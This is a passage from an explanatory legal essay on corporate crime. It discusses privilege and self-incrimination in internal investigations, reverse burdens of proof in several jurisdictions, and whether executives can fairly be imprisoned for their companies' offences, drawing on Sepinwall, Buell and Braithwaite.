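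Australian companies have been less forthcoming. Six St James Hall's *Serious corporate crime deferred prosecution agreements* (2016) noted that privilege would often keep material from internal investigations away from Australian prosecutors, and that handing it over, though commonplace in America, would be a significant change. If a duty to identify those responsible left privilege untouched, a company could give a court its conclusions while withholding the interviews behind them. The court would then have little basis for judging whether the company had blamed the right person.

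The right against self-incrimination creates a different difficulty, because American companies do not have it but the people who work for them do. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a case under the same food and drug law as *Park*, the Supreme Court said that a company cannot refuse to answer written questions because the answers might incriminate its officers. It must appoint someone who can answer without that risk. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the court held that the president of a company must hand over its records even if doing so incriminates him personally, but prosecutors may not tell a jury that he handed them over.

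An American court could probably require the company in the example case to produce the engineer's report, the drafts of the summary and an account of who received what. It could not force the vice-president to explain why the report went no further. Jurors may hold a person's silence against them in a civil case, but not in a criminal trial. American and Australian law deny companies the privilege against self-incrimination, while English law lets them claim it unless a statute overrides it.

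An employer can put pressure on staff that the state cannot, because it can usually fire anyone who refuses to talk. If the company is acting on a prosecutor's behalf, that pressure begins to look like compulsion by the state. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that the government had effectively outsourced its investigation of interest-rate rigging at Deutsche Bank to the bank's lawyers. The lawyers had interviewed Gavin Black, a trader who would have lost his job if he had refused. The judge treated his answers as compelled, but she let his conviction stand because prosecutors had not used them at trial. An appeals court later overturned the conviction for other reasons.

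Prosecutors went further with the accounting firm KPMG, pressing it to stop paying the legal fees of former employees under investigation. Braithwaite cites the firm's 2005 settlement as an example of deep reform, since KPMG closed its private tax practice and cooperated fully in the investigation. But a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of the former employees because of the pressure over fees, and an appeals court agreed. The accountability model would make such conflicts more common, because it gives every company under a court order a reason to please the court even when that harms its employees.

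In *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to two that making a car's keeper say who was driving did not violate the right to silence. The judges reasoned that the question was limited and that people who keep cars accept certain rules. An executive in a licensed industry also accepts rules, but explaining years of safety decisions is much more demanding than giving one name.

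### How to make the answer more reliable

Fisse and Braithwaite expected companies to look for scapegoats, and included supervision, monitoring and protections for accused employees in their model. Their requirement that companies settle responsibilities in advance is probably the most useful protection for junior staff, because a company can't easily shift the blame after an accident if it has already documented who was responsible. A company could still choose its "vice-president responsible for going to jail" in advance, so an outsider has to check that the person named has real authority.

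Companies also differ in what they take responsibility to mean. *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime* (Braithwaite and Fisse, 1985) draws on interviews with 30 head-office executives in a study of Japanese firms. In some companies the most senior person accepts the blame as a matter of honour, while others look for the individual at fault. Braithwaite and Fisse favoured letting companies propose their own principles. This respects how a business works, but a senior person who resigns out of honour can end an inquiry before anyone has learned who knew.

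Another protection is to require someone inside the company to bypass the chief executive and report to the regulator. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed that companies write their own safety rules for a regulator to approve, and that an internal compliance group enforce them. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the regulator or face prosecution. In the example case, the vice-president could not have quietly shelved the report if the engineer had also sent it to such a group. The regulator would have learned of the problem even if the chief executive had not.

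Courts can make self-investigation more credible by having directors with no connection to the events choose the investigators, and by letting accused employees see the evidence and reply before the report is final. The NSW commission's audits would help catch a company that nominally disciplines someone but rehires them as a consultant. Each safeguard adds to the cost, though one of the model's main attractions was that companies could investigate more cheaply than the state.

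Later experience suggests that prosecutors don't always check whether companies keep their promises. Braithwaite reports that only 55 of 255 American settlements in one dataset required companies to evaluate whether their compliance programmes worked. He also concedes that the drug company Pfizer negotiated one integrity agreement after another as new offences came to light. Reactive fault is supposed to deal with companies like this, but it can't if the regulator responds to each broken promise by asking for a new one.

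### Proposals for technology firms

Some proposals would apply parts of these rules to technology companies, although none appears to adopt the full accountability model. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) set out options for reforming the law of England and Wales, including a failure-to-prevent offence covering computer misuse, data protection and the interception of communications. Parliament created such an offence for fraud the following year but has not created one for data. Darryl Slabe has since proposed a failure-to-prevent offence for AI.

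A data version would leave a gap because it would require someone to have committed an underlying offence, and poor data security is usually not a crime in Britain. It might cover a company whose employee unlawfully obtained customers' data to benefit the company, but probably not one that left the data unprotected.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further when evidence is missing. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a person claiming compensation has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This presumption is easier to trigger than the American one because the claimant doesn't have to show that the company hid anything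 on purpose.

The directive is about compensation, so a company that does not want to reveal who knew of a defect can accept the presumption and pay damages. A large technology firm might find that worthwhile. A rule meant to reach the vice-president or the chief executive would need to punish the company for withholding names in a way it could not treat as a business expense, such as suspending its licence or requiring a director to answer personally to the court.

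## Does reversing the burden of proof violate the presumption of innocence?

Requiring the accused to prove a point conflicts with the presumption of innocence, but courts often allow it. Judges in Europe, Britain and Canada ask whether the rule is a reasonable response to a real problem. American judges look mainly at how the legislature defined the crime.

The presumption of innocence protects people from conviction while there is a reasonable doubt about their guilt. Suppose jurors think there is a 45% chance that an executive took reasonable steps. They have to acquit if the prosecution must prove that the executive didn't take those steps, but if the executive bears the legal burden, they have to convict despite their reasonable doubt.

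An evidential burden does not have this effect, because once the accused has produced some evidence, any reasonable doubt leads to acquittal. *Evidential or legal burdens on the defence* (2004), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes the senior British judge Lord Bingham, who wrote that an evidential burden "is not a burden of proof". The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to interpret legislation compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights where possible, so they sometimes interpret "prove" in a statute as "produce some evidence", a technique lawyers call reading down. If Parliament placed too heavy a burden on executives, judges would probably weaken it in this way.

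### Smugglers, drivers and traders

In July 1979 Amosi Salabiaku went to an airport near Paris to collect a parcel of African food. He left with a padlocked trunk, against an airline official's advice, and customs officers found 10 kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. Two days later a parcel of food with his name on it turned up in Brussels. A French appeal court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the drug charge but upheld his smuggling conviction, with a fine of 100,000 francs. Customs law held anyone in possession of smuggled goods liable unless they proved force majeure, an event they could neither foresee nor avoid.

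In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of the presumption of innocence. It accepted that criminal law can contain presumptions against the accused if they are kept to "reasonable limits" that reflect how much is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. France's case was stronger because its courts had weighed the evidence about Salabiaku, including a warning he had received, instead of applying the presumption automatically.

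Britain's highest court, then the House of Lords, was stricter in *R v Lambert* (2001). Lambert was serving seven years for possessing cocaine with intent to supply. He said he had not known he was carrying drugs, and the trial judge had told the jury that he had to prove it. Most of the Law Lords thought this disproportionate and interpreted the burden as only evidential, meaning that he had to raise enough evidence to put his knowledge in question and the prosecution then had to prove it. Lambert still lost his appeal, partly because the court held that the Human Rights Act did not apply to events before it came into force, the Law Gazette reported.

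In 2004 the House of Lords decided two appeals together and reached opposite results. In *Sheldrake v DPP*, a man had been in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. He had a defence if he proved he was not likely to drive while still over the limit. The Lords unanimously left the legal burden on him because drunk drivers kill people and he was best placed to show what he had intended to do.

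The companion case concerned a man accused of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation. His defence required him to prove that he had joined before the ban and had taken no part in the organisation's activities since. A majority of three to two read this requirement down to an evidential burden. Lord Bingham noted that the offence could cover people who had done nothing blameworthy, and that they would struggle to prove their inactivity because "terrorist organisations do not generate minutes, records or documents".

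That defendant faced up to ten years in prison, but the possible sentence cannot fully explain the result. A year earlier, in *R v Johnstone*, the Lords had supported a legal burden for people accused of trading in counterfeit goods, who faced the same maximum. A trader can choose reputable suppliers and keep records of where the goods came from.

### Did the workplace safety rule depend on there being no prison?

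Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, the British rule Lord Brennan cited in the banking debate, makes employers prove that they did everything reasonably practicable for safety. In May 2002 a Crown Court judge interpreted it as imposing only an evidential burden, which meant employers had to raise evidence that they had done so but not prove it, according to CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*. That December the Court of Appeal restored the full legal burden of proof in *R v Davies*.

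Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger had crushed one of his subcontractors to death. The court accepted that section 40 made "some inroad" into the presumption of innocence but found it justified. Davies had chosen to run a business in a regulated field, was in charge of it, and knew what precautions he had taken. If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would focus on what the authorities thought he should have done, and in complicated cases only the defendant might have the expertise to answer that.

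The judges also relied on the fact that the prosecution had to prove that the defendant owed a duty and had exposed someone to a risk before the burden shifted to the defendant. They said that proving this "is not a formality", according to *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, a digest of the ruling, because the cause of an accident may be unknown.

Their last reason was that Davies did not face imprisonment, but Parliament soon introduced prison terms of up to two years for most of these offences in a 2008 Act. In December of that year the Lords considered section 40 in *R v Chargot*. Lord Hope approved *Davies* and said that the heavier penalties did not make the burden disproportionate. According to *Don’t mention rights* (2008), another post on the New Zealand blog, he compared employers to the traders in *Johnstone* and contrasted them with people like Lambert, who might have no idea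 what they were carrying.

A director tried to reopen the question at the Court of Appeal in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), after a resident of his company's care home died after being scalded in a bath. His lawyer argued that *Davies* was decided when a convicted director could not go to prison. The court refused permission to appeal because the Lords already knew about the new prison terms when they approved *Davies*.

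The absence of prison was therefore one reason for the *Davies* ruling but not an essential one. The authority on prison is still rather thin, because Lord Hope dealt with the point in a couple of sentences and the judges in 2021 mainly held that they had to follow him. Prison is also a real possibility, since around 8% of convictions of individuals in 2019/20 led to immediate custody, according to Green and Moody (2021) in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*.

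The company's lawyers argued that the number of people hurt cannot by itself justify a reverse burden. Road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018, yet prosecutors bear the legal burden when they charge someone with dangerous driving. This is a good argument, but the court did not need to answer it.

*Davies* also gives only limited support for reversing the burden of proof against executives, because Davies was the employer and the safety duty was his own. When a director is charged under section 37, section 40 makes the company's offence easier to prove, but the prosecution must still prove the director's consent, connivance or neglect. These rulings therefore do not settle whether Parliament could require directors to disprove their own neglect or face prison.

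### Canada: prison needs a defence of due diligence

Canadian courts have tied the question more directly to prison. A British Columbia law punished anyone who drove while banned or suspended with at least seven days in prison, whether or not they knew about the ban. The law imposed absolute liability, which requires no fault and allows no defence of reasonable care. In the *BC Motor Vehicle Reference* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the law violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms because the state cannot combine absolute liability with possible imprisonment.

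That left open who should have to prove reasonable care. In *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), prosecutors charged a travel company with misleading advertising for offering holidays at "wholesale prices" that were higher than what it had paid. The offence carried up to five years in prison for an individual. The accused had a defence if it proved due diligence and had promptly corrected the advertisement.

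The judges struck down the requirement to correct the advertisement because it could send a careful person to prison for failing to publish a correction. But they voted five to four to uphold the legal burden of proving due diligence. Justice Peter Cory thought that prosecutors would find it almost impossible to prove carelessness when the company held the evidence, and that people who enter a regulated trade accept its conditions. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer, dissenting, thought an evidential burden would have been enough. He also suggested that a law aimed only at companies would raise fewer problems, because criminal law is much less criminal in nature when the accused is a company.

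Under the two rulings, a Canadian law could probably make executives prove due diligence even if they faced prison, but it could not deny them that defence. However, the majority was narrow, and the accused was a company, which could not go to prison.

### The United States: the wording of the crime matters most

*In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old New York boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's purse. The family court judge found him guilty on the balance of probabilities, which state law allowed for children, and sent him to a training school where he could have spent up to six years. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to constitute the crime.

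The ruling did not explain which facts those are. In *Patterson v New York* (1977), a man had shot his estranged wife's companion. New York defined murder as intentionally causing a death, and reduced it to manslaughter if the accused proved that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. The Supreme Court upheld the rule five to three, because the prosecution had proved everything in the definition of murder and the disturbance was not part of it. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that a legislature could now shift the burden just by rewriting the crime's definition.

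The majority said there were limits but did not define them precisely. *Sandstrom v Montana* (1979) clarified one of them. The trial judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Because intent was part of the crime, the Supreme Court held that such an instruction could not replace proof of it.

Congress could probably make it an offence for an executive to be in charge when the company breaks a safety rule, with a defence for those who prove that they took reasonable steps, but it could not make it an offence to knowingly conceal a danger and then presume that the executive knew about it.

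### Knowledge, precautions and consent to regulation

British judges are more suspicious than American judges of arguments based on how an offence is drafted. In *Lambert*, Lord Steyn observed that a drafter can take part of a crime out of its definition and turn it into a defence. Glover (2006), in *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof*, repeats earlier scholars' example that "all animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "all animals which are not gorillas have four legs". But Glover thinks the choice of wording can reflect a real moral judgement. Parliament may regard being drunk in charge of a car as wrong in itself, and treat it as an excuse that the person was not going to drive.

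For executives, the answer depends on what makes their conduct wrong. If the vice-president in the example case is accused of concealing the danger, knowledge is the core of the wrong, and a rule presuming it would resemble the one in *Lambert*. If the charge is failing to run the business safely, the regulator can first prove that the vice-president was responsible for an area in which the company broke the law. Requiring the vice-president to show that they took reasonable steps then looks more like *Davies*. This requirement is also fairer because people can document what they did, while the chief executive would find it much harder to prove never having heard about something.

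Unlike terrorist organisations, companies keep minutes, but those records belong to the company, and an executive dismissed after an accident may no longer be able to see them. Courts consider whether an accused has a real opportunity to rebut a presumption, so a reverse burden would be easier to defend if the law also gave former executives access to the relevant records.

Glover wants judges to give more weight to a person's choice to take part in a regulated activity. He argues that someone who voluntarily takes up a lawful but dangerous activity can be taken to have accepted a reverse burden as a condition of the "licence", and that courts should normally presume such a burden to be justified. This argument fits a senior banker with a written statement of responsibilities quite well, but it fits the vice-president less well if nobody had said which dangers the job covered.

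### Four ways to design the rule

The table applies once the authorities have proved the company's violation and, where an executive is accused, that the executive was responsible for that area. The accused must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they took reasonable steps.

| Design | Britain and Europe | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on the company alone, with a fine | Well established | Probably allowed | Allowed if the law treats precautions as a defence |
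| Ban from office | Usually outside the criminal presumption | Usually outside it | Usually outside it |
| Civil fine on an executive | Presumption can apply, but less strictly; probably allowed | Usually outside it | Usually outside it |
| Prison for an executive | Uncertain where the executive must disprove personal fault | Probably allowed, on a five-to-four precedent | Allowed only if lack of precautions is not part of the crime |

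Australia has no national bill of rights, so its federal Parliament can generally reverse the burden of proof if it uses clear words. The objections to the ALRC's Proposal 9 were mostly about whether Parliament should reverse the burden.

Placing the burden of proof on the company alone is among the safest designs, because a company cannot go to prison, normally keeps the relevant records and has chosen its line of business. British law already does this in section 40 and in the failure-to-prevent offences.

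A ban is about as likely as a fine to survive a legal challenge, though it may hurt an executive far more. The European Court of Human Rights treated the disqualification of company directors as regulatory rather than criminal in *DC, HS and AD v United Kingdom* (1999). In *Hudson v United States* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that the fines and banking bans a regulator had imposed on three bank officers were civil. Courts see a ban mainly as a way to protect the public. An executive can still demand a fair hearing, and a ban that lasts much longer than needed to protect the public would be easier to challenge.

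Fines are harder to classify. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Guindon v Canada* (2015) that a C$546,747 penalty on a lawyer for false tax receipts was not criminal, so she could not rely on the rights of people charged with an offence. In Europe, a fine meant to punish and deter can count as a criminal charge even if it is civil under national law. The presumption of innocence then applies, although the European Court of Human Rights does not always enforce criminal-trial protections as strictly for such fines.

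The most relevant recent ruling is about tax penalties. The British tax authority, HMRC, alleges that companies controlled by Parul Malde smuggled alcohol into Britain without paying tax. It issued notices making him personally liable for the companies' penalties, which totalled more than £30 million. According to Casemine's *HMRC v Sintra Global Inc*, the Court of Appeal held in 2025 that such penalties are criminal charges under the European Convention on Human Rights. HMRC must therefore prove the grounds for the penalty, including deliberate conduct and the officer's responsibility for it. But if Malde disputes that the companies owed the tax, he must prove that they did not.

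The judges worried that the controller of a company might otherwise let it fail without contesting the tax, then make HMRC prove everything again in the penalty case. The UK Supreme Court heard a further appeal on 2 and 3 November 2026 (*Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (Respondent) v Sintra Global Inc*, 2026) and does not appear to have ruled yet.

Devereux Chambers' *Court of Appeal decision on burden of proof in penalty appeals* describes the 2025 ruling as important for civil penalties more broadly. If the same approach applied to safety fines, the vice-president might have to prove that the company had not broken the rules, even if the company had already settled by accepting a fine. The regulator would still have to prove the vice-president's own fault. But the ruling rests partly on European case law that puts ordinary tax disputes outside the right to a fair trial,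 so it may not extend to safety fines. The judges added, however, that the burden would be proportionate even if the presumption of innocence applied.

In British privacy law, the burden of proof can depend on the type of proceeding. According to Casemine, the Court of Appeal held in *Doorstep Dispensaree* (2024) that a company appealing against a data protection fine must prove its case. But in *Shepherd v The Information Commissioner*, a criminal case from 2019, the same court held that a man who had passed on confidential reports bore only an evidential burden on his defence.

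A reverse burden is most open to legal challenge when the penalty is prison. *Davies*, *Johnstone* and *Wholesale Travel* all make this defensible, provided that the executive has to prove they took precautions rather than that they didn't know. But in each case the accused was the business itself or someone trading on their own account. An employee several levels down could argue that they neither chose the risk nor controlled it. A legislature that wanted prison terms could avoid most of this uncertainty by imposing only an evidential burden.

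## Is it fair to imprison a leader who neither did nor knew of the wrong?

A court can uphold a law that imprisons executives for their company's offence without deciding whether the law is fair. People who think it is fair usually argue either that running the company is enough to make an executive blameworthy, or that the executive is more to blame for not knowing than it first appears.

### The case for punishing leaders

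Leaders decide what a company rewards and how much it spends on safety. A chief executive can lead staff to cheat without telling them to, by setting a sales target they can hardly meet honestly. The chief executive collects a bonus if profits rise, but is much harder to convict than the staff who cheated if the cheating comes out.

Buell (2017), in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, argues against prison for most such leaders, but he also writes that workers who commit a crime have a partial moral excuse when management's incentives made it likely. Jurors in several prominent trials have called the junior employee on trial a scapegoat. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff opened accounts that customers had not requested, to increase sales and earn bonuses. The bank fired more than 5,000 employees. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, who had approved the pay system, resigned and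 forfeited millions of dollars, but there was no evidence that he had directed the fraud.

Fining the company does not solve this problem. In *Why Have No High Level Executives Been Prosecuted*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2013) writes that a company facing a case tends to hire a former prosecutor to investigate, report six months later that mistakes were made, pay a fine and promise reforms. The executives responsible keep their freedom and money, so they can treat the fine as a cost for shareholders and staff.

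Executives can also deliberately avoid learning of wrongdoing, and one who never asks about warning signs may be doing so. Reports of suspected mortgage fraud, which the banks themselves were filing, rose twentyfold between 1998 and 2005 and doubled again over the next four years. Rakoff thinks a senior banker who saw this might have asked why the bank's mortgage securities still had the highest credit rating.

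Rakoff opposes punishing people simply for being in charge. He writes that if the 2008 financial crisis came from a mere lack of caution, prosecuting executives for it would be scapegoating "of the most shallow and despicable kind". Convicting a leader who honestly did not know of the wrong therefore needs a separate argument.

### Sepinwall's argument from loyalty

The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall, in *Crossing the Fault Line in Corporate Criminal Law* (2015), offers one. She deliberately takes the hardest case, an executive who neither took part in the company's crime nor culpably failed to prevent it. Her argument has five steps:

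1. The company itself committed a crime. One employee's offence is not enough, but widespread fraud involving people at the highest levels would be.
2. Executives keep the company able to act, by maintaining its identity and the rules under which an employee's act counts as the company's. This connects them to the crime, but it is not what makes them blameworthy, because keeping a company going is usually a good thing.
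3. Companies reward executives for successes they did not cause. Sepinwall's example is Flamin' Hot Cheetos, a snack said to be the invention of a janitor at Frito-Lay. (Frito-Lay has since disputed the story, but her argument does not depend on it.) The chief executive of its parent company, PepsiCo, earned a bonus if the company met its earnings target, whoever had the ideas. She thinks such rewards make sense as recognition of an executive's commitment to a shared enterprise.
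4. The same commitment justifies blame. A loyal executive should accept a share in the company's wrongs as well as its successes. Outsiders have reason to hold the executive to this, because such loyalty is valuable and encourages executives to keep watch over the company.
5. If the crime is grave enough and the job demands enough commitment, the blame is sufficient for a criminal conviction.

Sepinwall does not propose prison. Her mildest penalty is the conviction alone. Her harshest adds a published apology and transfers all of the executive's incentive pay for the period of the offence to the victims. An executive who fought hard against the wrong beforehand might escape blame, but one who could not possibly have prevented it, or who joined the company afterwards, would still be to blame.

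On Sepinwall's view, the new chief executive of Skansen Interiors, who discovered that staff had been paying bribes and had the company report itself, would start out sharing the blame for bribes paid before the appointment. This is hard to accept, but Sepinwall does so because she thinks loyalty to a company does not depend on when a person joined. Few good managers would want to rescue a troubled company if they had to share the blame for its past wrongs.

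The comparison with bonuses is also weaker than it seems. A bonus is money both sides agreed on in advance, so its natural counterpart in a bad year is receiving no bonus or repaying an earlier one. Sepinwall herself says that withholding a bonus shows that the executive's fortunes are tied to the company's. A conviction publicly labels the executive a criminal, and they may lose a professional licence or their next job as a result. Her argument therefore supports taking back incentive pay better than it supports conviction, and an employment contract can allow the company to take back pay without a criminal court.

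### Albert, Brad and Clara

Buell agrees that leaders can bear serious moral responsibility for what their companies do. His "responsibility gap" arises because criminal law has no good way to turn that responsibility into punishment. He illustrates it with three invented chief executives.

Albert runs a chemical company and often skips work to play golf and drink scotch. On one of those days, worn-out equipment fails and the plant explodes, killing everyone inside.

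Brad runs a global bank that pays its traders large bonuses and, in bad years, lays off the unprofitable ones. Five traders in Frankfurt hide their losses for six months. By the time the losses are discovered, they have reached $1 billion, and the bank goes bankrupt within two months.

Clara runs a car company. She tells her designers to make a small car that costs no more than $15,000 and weighs no more than 1,500 pounds, then turns her attention to trucks. The designers meet both limits by fitting a cheap fuel tank that explodes in rear-end collisions, and 500 people die.

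Albert's offence, if he has committed one, is a failure to act. English and American criminal law punishes omissions only where a statute requires action or the person has a recognised duty, such as a parent's duty to a sick child. Buell finds no comparable criminal duty that a chief executive owes to employees. But a legislature can create one, and Australia and New Zealand have done so in their workplace safety laws. Albert would probably be guilty under those laws.

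Buell's deeper objection is that the head of a large company has to delegate nearly everything, so the only possible duty is to delegate properly, which is hard to define. He thinks Albert might have escaped even a charge of criminal negligence if he had hired a respected safety expert and asked to hear only about major costs. Courts can decide whether an executive met this duty, as they did when they convicted the head of Ports of Auckland and acquitted the director of Miller Logistics, but the penalty in the Auckland case was a fine.

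Brad's state of mind is the main obstacle in his case. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so carelessness is not enough. Brad created the bonus system, but banks have long paid their traders this way, and he would have preferred honest profits.

Clara is the most blameworthy of the three, because her order made a dangerous car more likely and she discouraged bad news. Even so, all cars kill some people, and the law allows companies to sell cheap ones. If a $15,000 limit is criminal, Buell asks, would $20,000 be acceptable? The answer may seem obvious after 500 deaths, but it was much less obvious when she gave the order.

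Since 2016, a senior manager in Britain whose decision causes a large bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years. The prosecution must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that their conduct fell "far below" what could reasonably be expected. The law does not appear to have led to a prosecution so far. Buell doubts that any court will ever imprison anyone under it, because large banks seldom go bankrupt and even more rarely can one decision be identified as the cause. He also objects that running a bank always carries some risk of failure, so knowingly taking such a risk is not blameworthy in itself.

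A warning would change each of the three cases. Albert would probably be reckless if someone had told him the day before that the equipment was about to fail. Brad probably would be too if the same bonuses had repeatedly led traders to falsify their books, as would Clara if her designers had told her that only a possibly unsafe tank would meet her limits.

### Does wilful blindness cover the leader who avoids knowing?

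Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a person as knowing a fact that the person deliberately avoided learning. This can apply to executives who make sure that no warning reaches them.

The US Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a rival's deep fryer, using a model sold outside the United States that had no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that, to be willfully blind, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Knowing of a risk and being indifferent to it is not enough.

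Rakoff relies on this judgment, but his banker might not meet its test. Failing to ask a question isn't clearly a deliberate action, and the prosecution would have to prove that the banker thought fraud was likely. Clara would avoid liability more easily, since she never suspected anything was wrong with the fuel tank.

Wilful blindness requires that an executive suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, so it works worst against those who avoid knowledge most thoroughly. An executive who tells an assistant to take a particular report away has probably guessed what is in it, but one who taught staff years ago never to send such reports has no particular report to be suspicious about.

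In the example case, the chief executive would be wilfully blind if they heard that an engineer thought the product was dangerous and then told the vice-president to leave the details out of the summary. A general dislike of bad news would not be enough, though it would be good evidence that the chief executive had failed to take reasonable steps. Wilful blindness replaces only the proof of knowledge, so the prosecution must still prove that the executive committed the crime or helped with it.

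### Negligence and short sentences

A law that punishes negligence would reach more of these leaders, because it does not require knowledge. People have long disagreed about whether negligence deserves prison. Buell reports that some theorists think it never deserves criminal punishment, because a person who did not notice a danger never chose to run the risk. Others accept mild punishment but don't think a large number of deaths should turn a small fault into a grave one, since many executives neglect their work and very few of them cause a disaster.

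Courts sometimes imprison people for negligence when many die. In 2003 a fire at the Station, a nightclub in Rhode Island with flammable insulation on its walls, killed 100 people. One of the owners pleaded no contest to 100 counts of involuntary manslaughter and spent nearly three years in prison.

The argument that negligent people made no choice is less convincing for someone like Albert. He repeatedly chose not to do a well-paid job that included preventing the explosion, even though he did not choose the explosion itself. An executive who overlooks one page on a busy day has made no such choice, so prison is easier to justify for sustained neglect of a known duty than for a single lapse. Laws that require gross negligence make a similar distinction, although a single lapse can also be gross negligence.

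Buell reads the *Park* doctrine as requiring no negligence at all, and finds it just about tolerable because the offence is a misdemeanour and the fines can be small. He traces it to older cases in which prosecutors used misdemeanour charges to fine company directors, for instance over a badly maintained toll road. Those cases were closer to modern regulatory enforcement than to the prosecution of serious crime, so they offer little support for even a short prison sentence.

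The DeCosters were each sentenced to three months in prison over their contaminated eggs. A short sentence does less harm to someone who did not deserve punishment, but that doesn't make it fair. Three months may have been fair if the DeCosters were negligent, as the trial judge's findings suggest, but any prison time would be hard to justify if they had taken every sensible precaution.

### Remedies other than prison

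Buell concludes that criminal law is a poor tool for managing large companies. He would rather change the companies themselves, by redesigning executives' pay and keeping companies small enough for a few people to control. He would also improve enforcement in dangerous industries, because regular visits from an inspector may focus executives' attention better than the remote prospect of prosecution.

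He also suggests making companies document how senior managers reviewed the facts and approved decisions. Buell recognises that this too would make prosecutions easier, because it would create evidence in cases where managers now seem detached from the wrong. It would also make prosecutions fairer, because leaders would know in advance which decisions they had to answer for.

Braithwaite takes a middle position. He argues that everyone responsible should be held to account, but punished no more than prevention requires. Most executives would then face something milder than a criminal sentence, which could be company discipline, a civil penalty or a ban. Bans are useful because they stop people from repeating the wrong, as when a reckless doctor loses the right to practise. Braithwaite also wants regulators to publish reports on whether companies have carried out promised reforms, so that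 customers and competitors can challenge false claims. He would reserve tough punishment for people who bear heavy responsibility and cover up what happened, and for those who repeatedly break their promises to reform.

His name for this is minimally sufficient punishment, the amount that prevents enough crime to leave people as free as possible from domination by others. To find that amount, a country would keep reducing punishment until there was evidence that crime was rising as a result. Braithwaite expects this to empty most prison cells, but he also wants more convictions of powerful people, whom he believes every country now punishes too little. He criticises Australia for not prosecuting any care-home company over deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, when most of the homes with many deaths had neglected their duties on infection control. (The state of Victoria has since prosecuted one.)

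Braithwaite does not count retribution among the purposes of punishment, so his principle would not clearly rule out convicting blameless chief executives if doing so prevented a great deal of crime. Their loss of freedom would be only one harm to weigh against the benefits. Buell sets a firmer limit, because he thinks the state should not normally punish blameless people, however useful it would be. The two positions can be combined by using an executive's blame to set the maximum punishment, and the need for prevention to decide how much of it to impose.

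The lesser penalties need justification too. A lifetime ban can hurt more than a short prison sentence, and it protects nobody if the executive was careful but unlucky. Taking back a bonus is easier to defend without proof of fault, since the bonus may have come from profits that the wrong produced.

### Four kinds of leader

Public debate about jailing executives tends not to distinguish between four kinds of leader: one who ordered the wrong, one who hid it, one who ignored warnings, and one who was merely in charge. The table shows what each argument implies for each kind.

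| Leader | Sepinwall | Buell | Braithwaite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the wrong | Guilty in the ordinary way; prison possible | Guilty in the ordinary way; prison possible | As much punishment as prevention needs, with credit for cooperating |
| Hid it | Guilty in the ordinary way of any crime of concealment | Guilty of concealment, but not automatically of the original wrong | The strongest case for tough punishment |
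| Ignored warnings | More blame than a leader who could not have prevented it | Probably reckless if the warning was specific and serious; otherwise doubtful | Must answer for it, usually through dismissal, a civil penalty or a ban |
| Was merely in charge | At most a conviction, loss of incentive pay and an apology | No serious criminal liability | Must answer for poor procedures, usually without criminal punishment |

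None of the three would imprison a leader merely for being in charge. Sepinwall accepts that jailing a few such leaders might make others more careful, but says that deterrence alone cannot justify punishing innocent people.

Stewart Parnell belongs in the first row because he pressed his staff to ship peanut products before test results had arrived. Joe Sullivan belongs in the second row because he concealed the Uber breach, even though outside hackers committed the original crime.

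At Wells Fargo, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division where staff opened the false accounts, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received probation. Stumpf's culpability is less clear. Buell writes that he had received at most a couple of warnings, perhaps buried in a lot of other information. He was never convicted of a crime, but in 2020 he accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. These sanctions are close to what Braithwaite recommends and far more severe than a misdemeanour fine.

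Clara doesn't fit neatly into any row, because she gave an order, but not an order to build an unsafe car. Whether it is fair to imprison her depends on how likely her order was to lead to an unsafe car, and on whether she had made it hard for anyone to tell her about it.

In the example case, the vice-president who shelved the engineer's report at least ignored a warning. If the vice-president also had someone remove any mention of the danger from the chief executive's summary, that would be hiding it. If the vice-president had asked a second engineer to check and been reassured, the decision might have been an honest mistake. The chief executive seems to have been merely in charge, but a single email could show that they belong in any of the other rows.

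Much of the demand to imprison leaders merely for being in charge probably comes from a suspicion that they knew of the wrong or took part in it. When a chief executive claims to have known nothing, people assume that evidence to the contrary has disappeared or never existed. If so, removing the need to prove fault is a crude response, because it would also convict executives who are telling the truth. Requiring companies to record who received serious warnings and what they decided would help distinguish those executives from the ones who are lying.

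## Does the threat of personal punishment make companies safer?

Someone who thinks punishing blameless executives is unfair might still accept it if it saved enough lives. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect that personal penalties can make companies safer, but few studies have measured the effect. Deaths have fallen under a South Korean law aimed at chief executives, which is the main modern test, but researchers have not shown that the law caused the decline.

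### When a fine on the company is enough

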